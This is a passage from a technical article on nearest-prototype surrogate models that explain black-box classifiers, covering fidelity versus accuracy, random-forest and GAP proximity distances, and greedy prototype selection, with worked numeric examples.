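# Nearest-prototype surrogates for black-box classifiers

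## What a nearest-prototype surrogate is

A nearest-prototype surrogate is a small, readable classifier that stands in for a large one whose calculations are too long for a person to follow. A classifier is a program that assigns each input a label from a fixed set, such as "spam" or "not spam". Many of the most accurate classifiers are large in this way. A random forest, for instance, combines the outputs of hundreds or thousands of decision trees. The surrogate stores a short list of example inputs, called prototypes. It finds the prototype most similar to a new input and returns the label that the original classifier gives to that prototype. A doctor who wonders why a model flags a patient as high risk can look at the earlier patient whose record determined the surrogate's answer.

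The original classifier, f, is a black-box model, meaning that a person can give it an input and read the label but cannot understand how it gets from one to the other. The surrogate, g, is a simpler model built to reproduce f's predictions. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) gives the usual reason for building one: a person can interpret the surrogate instead of f if the two are similar enough. Single decision trees and linear equations are common surrogates. A nearest-prototype surrogate consists only of examples and a way of measuring distance.

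Karolczak and Stefanowski (2024) describe two uses for the prototypes that their method, A-PETE, picks from a random forest's training data. The full list of prototypes gives a global explanation, which summarizes how the model divides up its inputs. The prototype nearest to an input gives a local explanation, which explains the prediction for that input. Both uses need a short list. Karolczak and Stefanowski capped two of the methods they compared at 20 prototypes because longer lists are hard for people to take in.

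### The rule

Each example on the list is a prototype, which stands for a group of similar inputs and carries the label that f gives it. A prototype is usually a real training example. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Alike Parts*, also require that there be far fewer prototypes than examples in the data set. If f misclassifies a training example that becomes a prototype, the prototype keeps f's wrong label, because g has to reproduce f's predictions, including the errors.

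Write P for the set of prototypes and d(x, p) for the distance between an input x and a prototype p. The nearest-prototype rule is

$$g(x) = f(p^*), \qquad p^* = \arg\min_{p \in P} d(x, p).$$

A nearest-prototype surrogate is a 1-nearest-neighbour (1-NN) classifier that stores only the prototypes. A 1-NN classifier gives an input the label of the closest stored example.

Building such a surrogate takes four steps. The builder first runs f on a data set, usually the training inputs, and records the labels it predicts. The builder does not use the true labels.

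The second step is to choose a distance. A familiar choice is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two lists of feature values. Tan, Soloviev and colleagues (2016) point out in *Tree Space Prototypes* that it ignores how the features relate to the labels, true or predicted. Two loan applicants may be far apart only because of a feature that has no effect on f. For tree ensembles, Tan and colleagues instead count how often two inputs fall in the same leaf of a tree. This requires access to the inside of f, so "black box" in this literature means a model that people cannot interpret, even if they have access to its internals.

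Third, the builder picks the prototypes, typically so that every training example has one close by. Finally, the surrogate classifies a new input by computing its distance to each prototype and returning the label of the nearest. The third step takes the most computation. In Karolczak and Stefanowski's procedure, the computation for selection grows with the square of the number of training examples, because the procedure compares them in pairs, while the computation for a prediction grows only with the number of prototypes.

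### The cells

With Euclidean distance the rule has a simple geometry. Take two prototypes, p and q. An input x is nearer to p when ‖x − p‖² < ‖x − q‖². Expanding both squares cancels the ‖x‖² terms and leaves

$$2(q - p)\cdot x < \|q\|^2 - \|p\|^2.$$

This inequality is linear in x, so the inputs nearer to p than to q form a half-space, bounded by a flat surface halfway between the two. The inputs nearer to p than to every other prototype form the overlap of several such half-spaces, called the cell of p. The cell is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in it stays inside it. The prototypes therefore divide the input space into one convex cell per prototype, and g returns a single label throughout each cell.

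The decision boundary of g (the set of points at which its label changes) consists of flat pieces, where cells with different labels meet. If the boundary of f curves, g needs many prototypes on both sides to approximate it closely. If f gives the same label to two separate regions, an exact copy needs at least one prototype in each, because a convex cell that covered both would also cover points between them. Other distances produce cells of other shapes, and with tree distance the cells need not be convex.

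### Fidelity and accuracy

Two different scores apply to a surrogate. Fidelity is the share of inputs, from a stated distribution, on which g and f give the same label. Accuracy is the share on which a model gives the true label y:

$$\text{fidelity} = \Pr[g(x) = f(x)], \qquad \text{accuracy of } g = \Pr[g(x) = y].$$

In practice, researchers estimate fidelity on test data that they did not use to select the prototypes, as Karolczak and Stefanowski do in *Alike Parts*. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) builds a general theory on the idea of fidelity, treating all explanations as surrogate models and scoring each by a discrepancy function, which measures the error between the surrogate's answer and the system's. For a classifier, the simplest discrepancy is 0 when the labels match and 1 when they differ, so fidelity is one minus the average discrepancy.

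Suppose the inputs are numbers spread uniformly from 0 to 10, and f returns "yes" from 3 to 7 and "no" elsewhere. In one dimension, the boundary between two neighbouring cells is the midpoint between their prototypes.

| Prototypes | Where g returns "yes" | Where g and f disagree | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5 and 9 | 3 to 7 | nowhere | 100% |
| 2, 5 and 9 | 3.5 to 7 | 3 to 3.5 | 95% |
| 2 and 5 | 3.5 to 10 | 3 to 3.5, and 7 to 10 | 65% |

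Moving the first prototype from 1 to 2 shifts one midpoint by half a unit, which makes the surrogate disagree with the black box on 5% of the inputs. Dropping the prototype at 9 causes much more disagreement, because the cell of the prototype at 5 then extends to 10. Repositioning the remaining two prototypes cannot fully correct this, because the "no" inputs lie in two separate regions and an exact copy therefore needs at least three prototypes. The highest agreement any two can reach is 70%.

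The midpoints between neighboring prototypes set the boundaries, so quite different prototypes can produce an identical surrogate. For example, prototypes at 2, 4 and 10 also put the boundaries at 3 and 7. Agreement with f also depends on the distribution of inputs. If the inputs came only from 0 to 7, the two-prototype surrogate in the last row would agree with f on 93% of them.

Now suppose the true answer is "yes" from 3.5 to 7. Then f is right on 95% of inputs. The surrogate with prototypes at 2, 5 and 9 is right on all of them, so it is more accurate than the model it copies. Its fidelity is still 95%. The surrogate with prototypes at 1, 5 and 9 is less accurate because it repeats every mistake f makes, but it is the better one for someone who wants to know what f does.

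High fidelity limits the gap in accuracy. If g and f agree on 95% of inputs, their accuracies differ by at most five percentage points. A small gap in accuracy is much weaker evidence of high fidelity. Two models that are each right on 90% of inputs may err on different inputs and agree on only 80%. If each is right on 70%, they are guaranteed to agree on only 40%.

Published work often fails to distinguish accuracy from fidelity. Tan and colleagues report that their prototypes perform as well as the original tree ensemble "or even better". This must refer to accuracy, because no surrogate can agree with f more often than f agrees with itself. *A-PETE* calls its measure fidelity to the forest's predictions, but reports scores of 0.73 for the forest and 0.74 for a surrogate with three prototypes on a diabetes data set. A forest compared with its own predictions would score exactly 1, so Karolczak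 and Stefanowski almost certainly compared both models with the true labels. Two models with those scores could in principle disagree on about half the cases.

Conversely, *Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025) calls fidelity "accuracy". The paper builds a surrogate for large language models that classify text, and uses the word for the share of the language model's classifications that the surrogate reproduces.

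### Where the idea came from

The nearest-neighbour rule dates from the 1950s, and in its plain form it stores every training example. In 1968 Peter Hart proposed the condensed nearest-neighbour rule to reduce the number stored. The procedure scans the training data, adds any example that would be mislabelled using only the examples stored so far, and repeats until a full scan adds nothing. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, credit Hart with the idea of the minimal consistent subset, the smallest set of training examples from which the nearest-prototype rule labels the whole training set correctly. The purpose was to build a classifier that stored fewer examples, not to explain another model.

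Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999) introduced the use of similar past cases to explain a model's predictions in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*. Past cases are a natural form of explanation in medicine, but neural networks and decision trees do not make predictions by recalling them. The researchers therefore used the trained model itself as the distance measure to find the training cases most similar to the one being explained. Later distances based on the trees of an ensemble work the same way.

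Bien and Tibshirani made readability the main goal of choosing prototypes. They wanted as few prototypes as possible, with each class's prototypes close to many of its own examples and to few examples of other classes. On 7,291 images of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, their most accurate set held 3,372 prototypes and had a test error of 2.49%, against 3.09% for 1-NN using all the images. Even a set this large was informative, because it kept only seven of the 1,005 images of the digit 1, which people write with little variation. These prototypes carried true labels, so they formed a classifier and not a surrogate. The same procedure yields a surrogate if the outputs of f replace the true labels.

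Bien and Tibshirani also note that condensation tends to keep examples on the border between classes, while their method keeps examples from regions where one class dominates. The examples that best represent a class are often not the ones that best reproduce a boundary. In the 0-to-10 example, prototypes in the middle of each region, at 1.5, 5 and 8.5, are as typical as possible and give 95% fidelity. Prototypes at 2.9, 3.1, 6.9 and 7.1 give 100% and show exactly where f changes its label, but none of them is a typical "yes" or "no".

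Tan and colleagues later combined these ideas for tree ensembles. They took the classes from the trained classifier, measured similarity with its trees, and tested the chosen examples as a nearest-prototype classifier.

### Two methods that resemble it

Some neural networks are built to classify inputs by comparing them with prototypes. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017) describes a network that classifies a handwritten digit as a 3 because its internal representation of the image is close to that of a prototypical 3. ProtoPNet, an image classifier from 2019, does something similar with characteristic patches of a picture. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025), such networks learn the prototypes along with the rest of the model, and make a prediction by combining the input's similarities to all the prototypes using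 a table of weights.

Fidelity, in the sense used here, does not apply to such a network, because it has no separate model to match. Its accuracy can still be measured. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for sorting explanation methods, makes the same distinction for rules. A rule that makes the prediction and an identical-looking rule from a surrogate have different standing as explanations, because the surrogate's rule comes from an analysis of another model's inputs and outputs.

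Whether a network is a surrogate depends on whether it is trained on another model's outputs, not on its architecture. Wei and colleagues' network looks much like a prototype network, but it is a surrogate because they train it on the outputs of a language model. It is not a *nearest*-prototype surrogate, because it adds up weighted similarities to many prototypes, so no single prototype determines the label.

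Showing similar past cases beside a prediction also resembles using a nearest-prototype surrogate. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, retrieve such cases to support the output of a black-box model, which still makes the predictions. Dodge (2022), in *Position*, objects that if the classifier does not work by comparing cases, the display wrongly suggests that the cases produced the label. He regards the explanation as sound only when the classifier is k-nearest-neighbours or something close to it. The cases can also contradict the prediction. Dodge cites an earlier experiment in which, for 16% of the test data, fewer than half of the people with identical features shared the label that the explanation was meant to support.

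A nearest-prototype surrogate g meets this condition only for its own output. The nearest prototype determines that output, so showing it is a sound explanation of g. Unlike a display of similar cases, g also predicts a label for every input, so anyone with access to f can count how often g and f differ.

### What "interpretable by design" covers

A model is interpretable by design if a person can follow how it gets from input to output without extra tools. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) distinguish this from explainability, which covers techniques for explaining a model after training, sometimes using only queries to the model. They list surrogate models among these techniques and warn that the resulting explanations can mislead.

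A nearest-prototype surrogate is both a transparent model and an after-the-fact explanation of a different model. Wei and colleagues call their method "interpretable-by-design", but this describes only the surrogate they train. The language model behind it is as opaque as before. The measured agreement between g and f is the only basis for applying conclusions about one to the other, and agreement on labels does not by itself show that f reaches them in the same way as g.

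With prototypes at 2 and 5, the surrogate g returns "yes" for the input 9 because 9 is nearer to 5 than to 2 and f returns "yes" for 5. This explanation is a complete and correct account of g, but it doesn't explain f's output for 9, which is "no".

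## Measuring similarity with the tree ensemble itself

The same prototypes can produce very different surrogates under different distance measures. Euclidean distance, the obvious choice, often works badly for copying a tree ensemble.

### Why distance in the raw features misleads

Suppose a lender describes applicants by age in years and income in dollars. The Euclidean distance from a 60-year-old who earns $40,000 is 40 to a 20-year-old with the same income and 500 to another 60-year-old who earns $40,500, so the 20-year-old is the closer match. If the lender records income in thousands of dollars, the second distance shrinks to 0.5 and the other 60-year-old becomes the closer match. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation removes this dependence on units, but it also gives typical differences in every feature equal weight, and f's predictions may depend more on some features than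 on others.

Categorical features cause a different problem. If the lender codes nurse as 1, teacher as 2 and lawyer as 3, a nurse is twice as far from a lawyer as from a teacher. Giving each job its own 0-or-1 column removes this false order, but the builder still has to decide how a difference in job compares with a ten-year difference in age. In *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest*, Yampolsky, Desai and colleagues (2024) single out the handling of categorical features and the dependence on scale as weaknesses of Euclidean distance.

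Features that have no effect on f can reduce g's accuracy the most. In the earlier example, f returns "yes" for numbers from 3 to 7. Suppose we add a second feature between 0 and 100 that has no effect on f, and the prototypes are (5, 10), labelled "yes", and (1, 85), labelled "no". For the input (4, 90), f returns "yes". The Euclidean distance is about 80 to the first prototype and about 6 to the second, so the second feature makes g return "no".

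Whitmore, George and Hudson (2018), in *Explicating feature contribution using Random Forest proximity distances*, trained a random forest on 361 chemical compounds to predict whether each would ignite easily in a diesel engine. They described the compounds by 6,135 features, which recorded the presence or absence of particular atoms and bonds. A distance that counts mismatches gives all these features the same weight, but Whitmore and colleagues point out that sharing a few highly discriminating features can matter more than sharing many others. The trained forest already contains information about which features are highly discriminating.

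### Random forest proximity

A decision tree sends an input through a series of questions about its features, such as "is income above $50,000?", to an end point called a leaf, which determines the tree's output. Two inputs that reach the same leaf have the same answer to every question along the way, so the tree gives them the same output.

Leo Breiman, who introduced random forests in 2001, defined the proximity of two inputs as the share of trees in which they fall in the same leaf. Write ℓₜ(x) for the leaf that x reaches in tree t, and T for the number of trees. Then

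$$\text{prox}(x, z) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[\ell_t(x) = \ell_t(z)], \qquad d(x, z) = 1 - \text{prox}(x, z),$$

where the bold **1** equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The second quantity is the tree distance. Here is the calculation for an input x and two prototypes in a forest of five trees. The numbers are names of leaves, and they have no meaning across trees.

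| | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Tree 4 | Tree 5 | Proximity to x | Distance from x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input x | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | | |
| Prototype A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3/5 = 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Prototype B | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2/5 = 0.4 | 0.6 |

The input shares a leaf with A in trees 1, 2 and 4, and with B in trees 2 and 3. A is therefore nearer, and g returns the label that f gives to A.

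This distance avoids the problems above. If the lender changes the units of income, the thresholds in the trees change with them and every applicant stays in the same leaf. A feature that no tree splits on has no effect on the distance. Tan and colleagues describe the resulting neighbourhoods as long along features that matter little and narrow along those that matter more. The distance needs no extra training because the trees already exist.

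Karolczak and Stefanowski replaced the categories in two of their six data sets with numbers before training the forests. A tree that treats these codes as ordinary numbers can only split them at a threshold. If teachers are coded between nurses and lawyers, for example, a single split cannot separate teachers from the other two. The order of the codes can therefore affect which inputs share a leaf, but their spacing cannot.

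### Tree distance and the triangle inequality

Tree distance, like geometric distances, obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from x to z by way of y is never shorter than going directly. *Random Forest for Dissimilarity-based Multi-view Learning* (2020) states otherwise, but a short argument shows that this is a mistake.

In a single tree, the distance between two inputs is 0 if they share a leaf and 1 otherwise. The triangle inequality could fail only if x and z were in different leaves while y shared a leaf with both, which is impossible because y is in only one leaf. Since the inequality holds in every tree, it also holds for the average over trees, including weighted averages with no negative weights. In the five-tree example, A and B share a leaf only in tree 2, so their distance is 0.8, which is less than the 0.4 + 0.6 of the route through x.

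The triangle inequality does fail for another distance with a similar name. *Random Forests for Metric Learning with Implicit Pairwise Position Dependence* (Xiong, Johnson and colleagues, 2012) trains a forest on pairs of points to predict whether the two are similar. Its "random forest distance" is the share of trees that output "dissimilar" for a pair. Each tree classifies each pair separately, so it can label x and y similar, y and z similar, and x and z dissimilar, which is impossible with leaf sharing.

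*Random Forest for Dissimilarity-based Multi-view Learning* also correctly notes that a tree distance of 0 means every tree puts the two inputs in the same leaf, even though the inputs may differ. This is useful for a surrogate, because f must then give both inputs the same label.

The nearest-prototype rule would work without the triangle inequality, since it only compares distances from one input. The inequality helps in judging a group of examples, because two examples that are both within 0.1 of a prototype are within 0.2 of each other.

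Tree distance is also proportional to a squared Euclidean distance. Each input can be represented as a vector with one coordinate per leaf in the forest, set to 1 for the leaves the input reaches and 0 for the rest. Two inputs differ in two coordinates for every tree that separates them, so the squared Euclidean distance between their vectors is 2T times their tree distance. *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities* (2018) likewise notes that one minus proximity defines a Euclidean distance matrix. In this larger space the cells around the prototypes are again convex with flat boundaries, while in the original feature space each cell is made up of boxes that need not be connected.

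### Boosted trees need unequal weights

In a random forest each tree has an equal say. Karolczak and Stefanowski state this as a condition for using their distance. Gradient boosted trees don't meet it. The training algorithm builds them one after another, and each new tree predicts a correction to the total of the trees before it. The ensemble's score for an input is a sum,

$$F(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \gamma_i h_i(x),$$

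where hᵢ(x) is the number that tree i outputs and γᵢ is its step size, which controls how much of the correction the algorithm applies. For two classes, the label depends on whether F(x) is above or below a threshold. Early trees often make large changes to the total, while many later ones make small adjustments.

In the 2020 version of their paper, Tan and colleagues gave each tree a weight to reflect this difference:

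$$d(x, z) = 1 - \frac{\sum_i w_i\, \mathbf{1}[\ell_i(x) = \ell_i(z)]}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \gamma_i^2\, \text{Var}(h_i).$$

The variance measures how much tree i's output differs between inputs. Multiplying a quantity by γᵢ multiplies its variance by γᵢ², so wᵢ is the variance of what tree i adds to the total. A tree that adds the same amount for every input has weight zero, as it should, because it cannot affect how inputs compare.

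In an ensemble of four trees with a step size of 0.5 and output variances of 36, 1.6, 1.2 and 1.2, the weights of Tan and colleagues are 9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Suppose an input x shares a leaf with prototype A only in the first tree, and with prototype B only in the other three. With equal weights, x is at distance 0.75 from A and 0.25 from B, so B is nearer. With the weights of Tan and colleagues, the distances are 0.1 and 0.9, so A is nearer. The first tree accounts for most of the variation in the score, so A is the more sensible match for reproducing f.

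The weights are still an approximation because each is computed from one tree alone, although a later tree may partly cancel an earlier one. The distance also treats two leaves as completely different even if their outputs are 0.50 and 0.51.

### A forest's prediction as a weighted vote

Tree distance shows which examples the forest treats alike. The forest's prediction can also be written in terms of training examples. For each tree, the training algorithm draws a random sample of the training data with replacement, so some examples appear several times and about 37% do not appear. Examples in the sample are in-bag for that tree, and the rest are out-of-bag. Only in-bag examples determine what the tree's leaves predict.

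When a new input x reaches a leaf, the tree can predict the average label of the in-bag examples there, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. If the leaf holds 20 examples, each contributes one twentieth of the prediction. Averaging over trees gives

$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_{j} w_j(x)\, y_j, \qquad w_j(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{c_t(j)\,\mathbf{1}[\ell_t(j) = \ell_t(x)]}{n_t(x)},$$

where yⱼ is the recorded label of training example j, cₜ(j) is the number of times j appears in the sample for tree t, and nₜ(x) is the number of in-bag examples in x's leaf, counting repeats. The weights add up to 1. The forest's prediction is therefore a weighted vote of the training examples, and an example has weight only if it shares a leaf with x in a tree for which it is in-bag.

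Some forests count votes instead of averaging label shares. Each tree votes for the majority label in the leaf that x reaches, and the forest returns the label with the most votes. The two procedures can disagree if leaves contain a mixture of labels. Suppose two trees put x in leaves with 60% "yes" examples and a third puts it in a leaf with none. Counting votes gives "yes" by two to one, but the average share of "yes" is only 40%. If every leaf is pure, meaning that all its in-bag examples have the same label, the two procedures always agree.

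Boström (2023), in *Example-Based Explanations of Random Forest Predictions*, uses the weighted vote as an explanation. The examples with non-zero weight account for a prediction exactly, but there may be too many for a person to take in. Boström therefore predicts using only the examples with the largest weights. In his experiments, this greatly shortened the explanations while predictive performance stayed the same or improved. These results concern accuracy rather than fidelity to the original forest.

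### GAP proximities

The original proximity does not give these weights, because it counts every shared leaf equally, regardless of how many examples the leaf contains or whether they were in-bag. Rhodes, Cutler and Moon (2022), in *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities*, show that this exaggerates how well a forest separates the classes. If a tree has pure leaves, two of its in-bag examples with different labels can never share a leaf. On a data set of sonar signals, the forest misclassified about 16% of examples when predicting each from trees that had not trained on it, but a plot based on the original proximities showed the two classes almost completely separated.

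Rhodes and colleagues instead define proximity as the example's weight in the forest's vote. For a training example i, they use only the set Sᵢ of trees for which i is out-of-bag:

$$p_{\text{GAP}}(i, j) = \frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{t \in S_i} \frac{c_t(j)\,\mathbf{1}[\ell_t(j) = \ell_t(i)]}{n_t(i)}.$$

GAP stands for "geometry- and accuracy-preserving". Rhodes and colleagues prove that a vote weighted by these proximities equals the forest's *out-of-bag* prediction, which is the prediction for a training example using only the trees in Sᵢ. The proof for regression is the averaging argument above. For classification by counting votes, the proof also assumes pure leaves. A new input is out-of-bag for every tree, so its weighted vote equals the prediction of the whole forest.

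The restriction to out-of-bag trees matters for prototypes because most prototypes are training examples. In a forest with pure leaves, every tree that trained on an example outputs that example's recorded label. These trees are a majority, about 63% on average, so f nearly always returns the recorded label for a training example, even if that label is wrong or the other trees would have predicted a different one. The out-of-bag prediction can differ from f(p), so a builder who wants g to reproduce f should not substitute it for f(p).

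Rhodes and colleagues also compared error rates on 19 data sets. On held-out test data, the GAP vote had the same error rate as the forest on 18 of them. On the other, a data set about cars, the rates differed by 2.3 percentage points, which Rhodes and colleagues attribute to random tie-breaking. The error rate of a vote weighted by the original proximities differed from the forest's by 11.5 points on a heart disease data set, but by only 0.6 points on a diabetes data set. The theorem is stronger evidence of fidelity than these error rates.

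*Quantile Regression using Random Forest Proximities* (2024) adds that only the GAP values, used as weights, recover the forest's predictions exactly. This is true if the same weights must work for any labels attached to the same leaves, but many other weightings give the same predictions for one particular set of labels.

GAP proximity is less convenient as a distance. It is not symmetric, because p(i, j) averages over the trees that did not train on i, while p(j, i) averages over those that did not train on j. It also depends strongly on leaf size. In a ten-tree forest, suppose x shares leaves of 30 examples with prototype A in three trees, and a leaf containing only prototype B in one tree. If each prototype appears once in the relevant samples, GAP gives A a proximity of 0.01 and B a proximity of 0.1, making B the nearer prototype, whereas the original proximity makes A nearer, by 0.3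 to 0.1. Yampolsky and colleagues use one minus the GAP value as a distance to find prototypes for random forests.

### One neighbour in place of a vote

The GAP theorem is about the combined votes of all the training examples. A nearest-prototype surrogate discards almost all of that information, first by removing every example that is not a prototype and then by ignoring every prototype except the nearest. Even a distance taken from the forest cannot make up for this loss.

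Consider a forest of ten trees and a surrogate with two prototypes, A with the label "yes" and B with the label "no".

| Trees | Prototype in the same leaf as x | Vote for x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | A | "yes" |
| 4 and 5 | B | "no" |
| 6 to 10 | neither | "no" |

The forest returns "no" by seven votes to three. The tree distance from x is 0.7 to A and 0.8 to B, so the surrogate returns A's label, "yes". In the last five trees, x falls in leaves that vote "no" but contain neither prototype. The distance doesn't count those votes because it depends only on whether two inputs share a leaf, and different leaves can have the same label.

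Adding prototypes may help. A "no" example that shares four of those last five leaves with x would be at distance 0.6 and would correct the error. But storing every training example would not guarantee a match with the forest. The seven "no" trees might group x with many different "no" examples, none of which shares more than two leaves with it, so A would remain the nearest example with three. Switching to GAP proximities would not solve the problem either, because the example with the largest weight can have one label while most of the total weight belongs to examples with another.

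There is, however, a condition under which the nearest prototype must give the right answer. Let m be the share of trees that vote for the label of p when the input is p itself. Every tree in which x and p share a leaf casts the same vote for both. At worst, all the trees that separate them vote differently for x, so

$$\text{share of trees that vote for } f(p) \text{ at } x \;\geq\; m - d(x, p).$$

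If the right-hand side is greater than one half, f gives x the same label as p. For example, if 95% of trees vote for the label of p and x is at distance 0.3, at least 65% vote for that label at x. Anyone who can inspect the forest can check this for an individual prediction. In the ten-tree case the condition cannot hold, because the nearest prototype is at distance 0.7. Even if all ten trees vote "yes" for A, the bound guarantees "yes" only 30% of the votes for x, which is the share it receives.

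The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A prototype at distance 0.9 can still have the right label, because the trees that separate it from x may vote the same way for both. The bound applies only to forests that give each tree one vote or average the trees equally. In a boosted ensemble, the weighted share of common leaves does not limit how much the total score can change.

### When an input shares no leaf with any prototype

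An input may share a leaf with no prototype in any of the trees, which puts every prototype at distance 1. The forest still returns a label for such an input, because the leaves it reaches contain other training examples, but the nearest-prototype rule needs a tie-break if the prototypes carry different labels. A program that takes the first minimum would give all these inputs the label of whichever prototype is stored first, so the surrogate would depend on the order of the list.

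Ties at distance 1, where the input shares no leaf with any prototype, are more likely when the list of prototypes is short and the leaves are small. They should be rarer in a large forest, which has more chances for at least one match, but an answer can still depend on very few trees. Karolczak and Stefanowski trained forests of 1,000 trees with no limit on depth. In a forest of that size, a prototype at distance 0.97 is chosen over one at 0.98 because it shares 30 leaves with the input instead of 20, and the other trees have almost no influence on the choice. Ties can also occur at smaller distances, because a forest of T trees can produce only T + 1 different distances.

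One way to separate tied prototypes is to measure how far apart two leaves are within a tree. *DiNo and RanBu* (2025) does this with the most recent common ancestor, the last question that both inputs reach. The distance between two leaves is the number of steps from that question down to the deeper leaf. If x and A separate at the final question, their distance in that tree is 1. If x and B separate at the first question and land three levels below it, their distance is 3. Leaf sharing treats both cases as a complete mismatch. *DiNo and RanBu* proves that the new distance is a metric on the leaves of a tree. On housing data, its values were more spread out than the original proximities.

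An older alternative to leaf sharing reduces proximity gradually with the number of branches, g, between two leaves. Each tree contributes e^(−wg), where w is a constant the builder chooses, and this value is never zero. Rhodes and colleagues note that in the original experiments this improved on leaf sharing only for forests of five or ten trees. It also requires a path length for every pair of examples in every tree, which takes a lot of computation in forests of hundreds or thousands of trees.

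Both measures have a weakness in classification trees with pure leaves. The training algorithm splits a group of examples only if it contains more than one label, so when a final split produces two pure leaves, they must have different labels. Two inputs separated by such a split are as close as inputs in different leaves can be, yet the tree always votes differently for them. Closeness higher up in the tree may still be informative, and averaging over many trees may reduce the problem, but a finer distance does not necessarily break a tie in favour of the label that f returns.

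The builder can also break ties with a fixed rule, such as choosing the label that f returns most often, or let g return no label. If g returns no label for some inputs, its fidelity depends on whether those inputs count as disagreements or are excluded.

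## Choosing the prototypes

After settling on a distance, the builder chooses which training examples to keep as prototypes. Nobody can try every combination, because there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick 10 examples from 1,000. Most methods therefore use a goal that is easier to compute than agreement with f, such as keeping every example close to a prototype.

### The k-medoids objective

The medoid of a group is the member with the smallest total distance to the other members. Unlike an average, it is always a real example, and finding it requires only distances, so tree distance works as well as Euclidean. The k-medoids problem extends this to k examples, chosen so that the total distance from every example to the nearest of them is as small as possible. Karolczak and Stefanowski apply it class by class in A-PETE:

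$$L(P) = \sum_{c} \sum_{x \in X_c} \min_{p \in P_c} d(x, p),$$

where X_c is the set of training examples in class c and P_c is the set of prototypes in that class. Each example may count only prototypes of its own class. Without this restriction, an example near the decision boundary could count as well covered because a prototype with the other label is close to it, and that prototype would make g give the wrong answer. The general formula in Karolczak and Stefanowski's *Alike Parts* omits the restriction.

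If the aim is to match f, the classes must come from f's predictions, not the true labels. Suppose f labels the training examples at 0, 1 and 2 on a line as A and those at 5, 8 and 9 as B, but the true label of the example at 5 is A. If the classes come from the true labels, a surrogate with prototypes at 1, 5 and 8 returns A up to 6.5, which contradicts f at 5. With f's labels, the same prototypes put the boundary at 3.

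Correcting the prototypes' labels after selection would fix this case but not every case, because the objective would still have counted some examples as covered by prototypes that f labels differently.

For a forest with fully grown trees, the two groupings are almost the same on the training data, because such a forest nearly always predicts the recorded label of an example it trained on. The choice between them matters more when the trees are shallow or when the prototypes come from data that f did not train on.

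### The greedy algorithm SM-A

In the 2020 version of their paper, Tan and colleagues proposed a greedy algorithm, SM-A, for this objective. It adds one prototype at a time and never removes any:

1. Give each class a placeholder prototype at distance 1 from every example.
2. For each training example not yet on the list, calculate how far L would fall if it joined.
3. Add the example that produces the largest fall.
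4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list has k prototypes, then discard the placeholders.

The placeholders give L a value before the list has any real prototypes. Tree distance never exceeds 1, so a placeholder is never closer to an example than a real prototype of the same class.

On the six examples above, with distances divided by 10 to keep them below 1, L starts at 6. A prototype at 1 is 0.1 from both 0 and 2, so it reduces class A's total from 3 to 0.2, a gain of 2.8. The best candidate in class B is 8, with a gain of 2.6. The algorithm therefore picks 1 first and 8 second.

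| Prototype added | Gain | L afterwards | Where g changes its label |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 6.0 | |
| 1 (class A) | 2.8 | 3.2 | nowhere, because g always returns A |
| 8 (class B) | 2.6 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| 5 (class B) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 |

The third pick goes to class B because its examples are more spread out. A second prototype in class A would gain only 0.1.

### What the guarantee covers

A greedy algorithm can make an early choice that should later be undone. For example, if a single class has examples at 0, 1, 5, 9 and 10, SM-A first picks 5, the best single prototype. Whichever example it adds next, L is at least 1.0. The best pair, 1 and 9, gives an L of 0.6 but does not include 5.

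SM-A always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest improvement that any list of the same length could make. This holds because a new prototype helps an example only if it is closer than the ones already on the list, so adding a candidate later never helps more than adding it earlier would have.

Suppose the best list has m prototypes. Adding all of them to the current list would close the gap between the current improvement and the best one. Because gains diminish, at least one of the m would close at least 1/m of the gap if added on its own, and the greedy choice closes at least as much. After m steps, the remaining gap is therefore at most a fraction (1 − 1/m)^m of the best improvement, and this fraction is less than 1/e.

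In the five-example case, SM-A improves L by 4.0, which is 91% of the 4.4 achieved by the best pair. But the total distance left over is two thirds larger than with the best pair. The guarantee applies to the improvement from the placeholder starting point, which is easy to improve on. With three prototypes in the six-example case, the largest possible improvement is 5.7. A list with 63% of that improvement would leave L at 2.4, eight times the minimum of 0.3.

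Vidal and Ferry point out that exact solvers now handle many problems of this kind, and that on smaller data sets a builder can compare a fast method with the known optimum. This would show how far the total distance from the greedy choice exceeds the minimum on a particular problem.

Neither the guarantee nor an exact solution ensures fidelity. Suppose inputs are spread uniformly from 0 to 10 and f changes its label at 4.5. The surrogate with prototypes at 1 and 8 agrees with f everywhere. Adding the third pick halves L but reduces fidelity to 85%, because g now returns B between 3 and 4.5. If f instead changes its label at 3, the same pick raises fidelity from 85% to 100%. L is the same in both cases because it depends only on the six examples and their labels.

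For random forests, the average distance to the nearest prototype is loosely linked to how often g agrees with f. By the bound derived earlier, g agrees with f on any input whose distance to its nearest prototype is below m − ½, where m is now the share of trees that vote for that prototype's label. If all the trees agree on each prototype's label, this threshold is 0.5. An average distance of 0.2 then means that at most 40% of the examples can be at 0.5 or farther, so g matches f on at least 60% of them. With deep trees the average distance can easily exceed 0.5, and then this argument guarantees nothing.

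### Dividing the list between classes

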